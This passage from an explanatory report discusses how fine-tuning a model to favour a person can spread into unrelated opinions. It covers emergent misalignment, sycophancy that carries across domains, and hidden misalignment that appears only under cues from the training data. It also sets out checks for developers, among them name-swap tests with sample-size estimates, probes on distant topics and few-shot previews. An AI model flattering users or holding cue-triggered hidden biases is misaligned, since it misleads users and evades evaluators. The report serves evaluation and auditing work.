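The rates depend on how strictly the judge's rules define unsafe advice. A judge using the stricter rules from the original work on emergent misalignment classed 4 per cent of a large set of answers as misaligned, compared with 25 per cent classed as unsafe under the main rules. The last layers still had the lower slope.

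Training only the last layers may also limit useful learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the last layers of Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on new kinds of text and in other languages also rose less steeply with its accuracy on Wikipedia passages. They don't know why depth matters. Steering had its strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope for steering did not fall steadily with depth, so the location of a behaviour inside the model does not explain the result.

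Sycophancy was about as common outside the training domain as within it, whether the researchers trained the model's first layers or its last. A model that flattered users on legal questions half the time also flattered them on financial questions about half the time.

Nobody knows which pattern a preference for a person would follow. Praise for the engineer resembles flattery, and if the preference behaves like sycophancy, training only the last layers would not help. If it leads to dubious claims about her products, it may behave more like unsafe advice. The experiment also tracked one behaviour across topics, whereas a preference can spread by producing a different behaviour, such as a changed opinion about criminal justice. To apply the method, a developer would have to measure how often the model prefers the engineer and how far its other opinions move, then check whether the relationship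 between the two is linear.

### Checks on a finished model

Some spread may remain after any of these remedies, so the developer also needs to test the finished model and decide how people should use it. Telling the model to be fair is unreliable, as the grading experiments in *Value Leakage* showed.

| Measure | Tested on models? | Tested on people? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding names | Yes, with company labels | Yes | Spread to topics that don't involve the person |
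| Scoring one quality at a time | Yes, on student essays | Yes | An impression that raises every score |
| Name-swap tests | Yes, mostly with companies | Yes | Spread to topics that don't involve the person |
| Questions on distant topics | Yes, after training on economics and music | No | Topics nobody thought to include, and effects that need a cue |
| Few-shot preview | Yes, for several kinds of training | Does not apply | Effects that appear only after training |

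Hiding names and scoring qualities separately are ways to use a model that may be biased. If a company uses the model to rank job applications, it can remove the applicants' names and former employers first. This takes little work, but it doesn't help when the question is about the person. Scoring qualities separately takes one request per quality instead of one for all of them, and the model may still raise all the engineer's scores if her application identifies her. Both ideas come from work on people, and the tests on models did not involve a person the model had learned to favour.

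A name-swap test before release would show whether the model treats her differently. The developer has to ask each question often enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of answers needed with each name is

*n* ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the smallest gap worth finding. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. If a model's forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, finding a gap of 3 points takes about 180 answers for each name. Twenty would be enough only for a gap of about 9 points.

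For topics that don't involve the person, the developer has to compare the trained model with the original and, to account for drift, with copies trained to praise other people. The method Graham and colleagues used for economics and music would work here too, but they point out that it can't detect changes on topics the tester didn't anticipate.

Average scores on neutral questions can also miss rare but serious answers. Graham and colleagues therefore asked 85 leading questions designed to bring out hard-right views, and rated how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, and the version trained to prefer country music scored 0.65. The version trained on right-leaning economics scored only 0.28, although both versions had shifted by nearly the same amount on average on ordinary political and social questions.

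The test should also include cues from the training examples. If those examples praise the engineer's bridges, the developer could ask the model about Roman history with and without mentioning bridges. The developer could also ask in both the format of the training examples and plain conversation. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment with changes as small as these.

These tests are worth running even when the developer never intended to teach a preference. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 50 answers to workplace questions, on topics such as hiring and performance reviews, written in the style of a personnel consultant who stresses systemic causes. Its answers on other topics moved left about 90 per cent as far as those of the version trained on left-leaning economics.

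Putting a few training examples in the original model's prompt can give a warning before training, although this few-shot preview missed almost all of the rightward shift in the economics experiment. Graham and colleagues also tried it on examples that other researchers had used to train a model to claim consciousness. The prompted model showed the related opinions 27.4 per cent of the time, close to the 31.5 per cent after fine-tuning. Telling the model to play a conscious AI gave 82.3 per cent, so the training examples previewed the result of fine-tuning much better than a description of the character did.

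The preview showed no broad misalignment on insecure code, although fine-tuning on the same code does produce it, so a developer still has to test the trained model when a preview shows no shift. If a preview does show one, the developer can rewrite the examples before paying for training.
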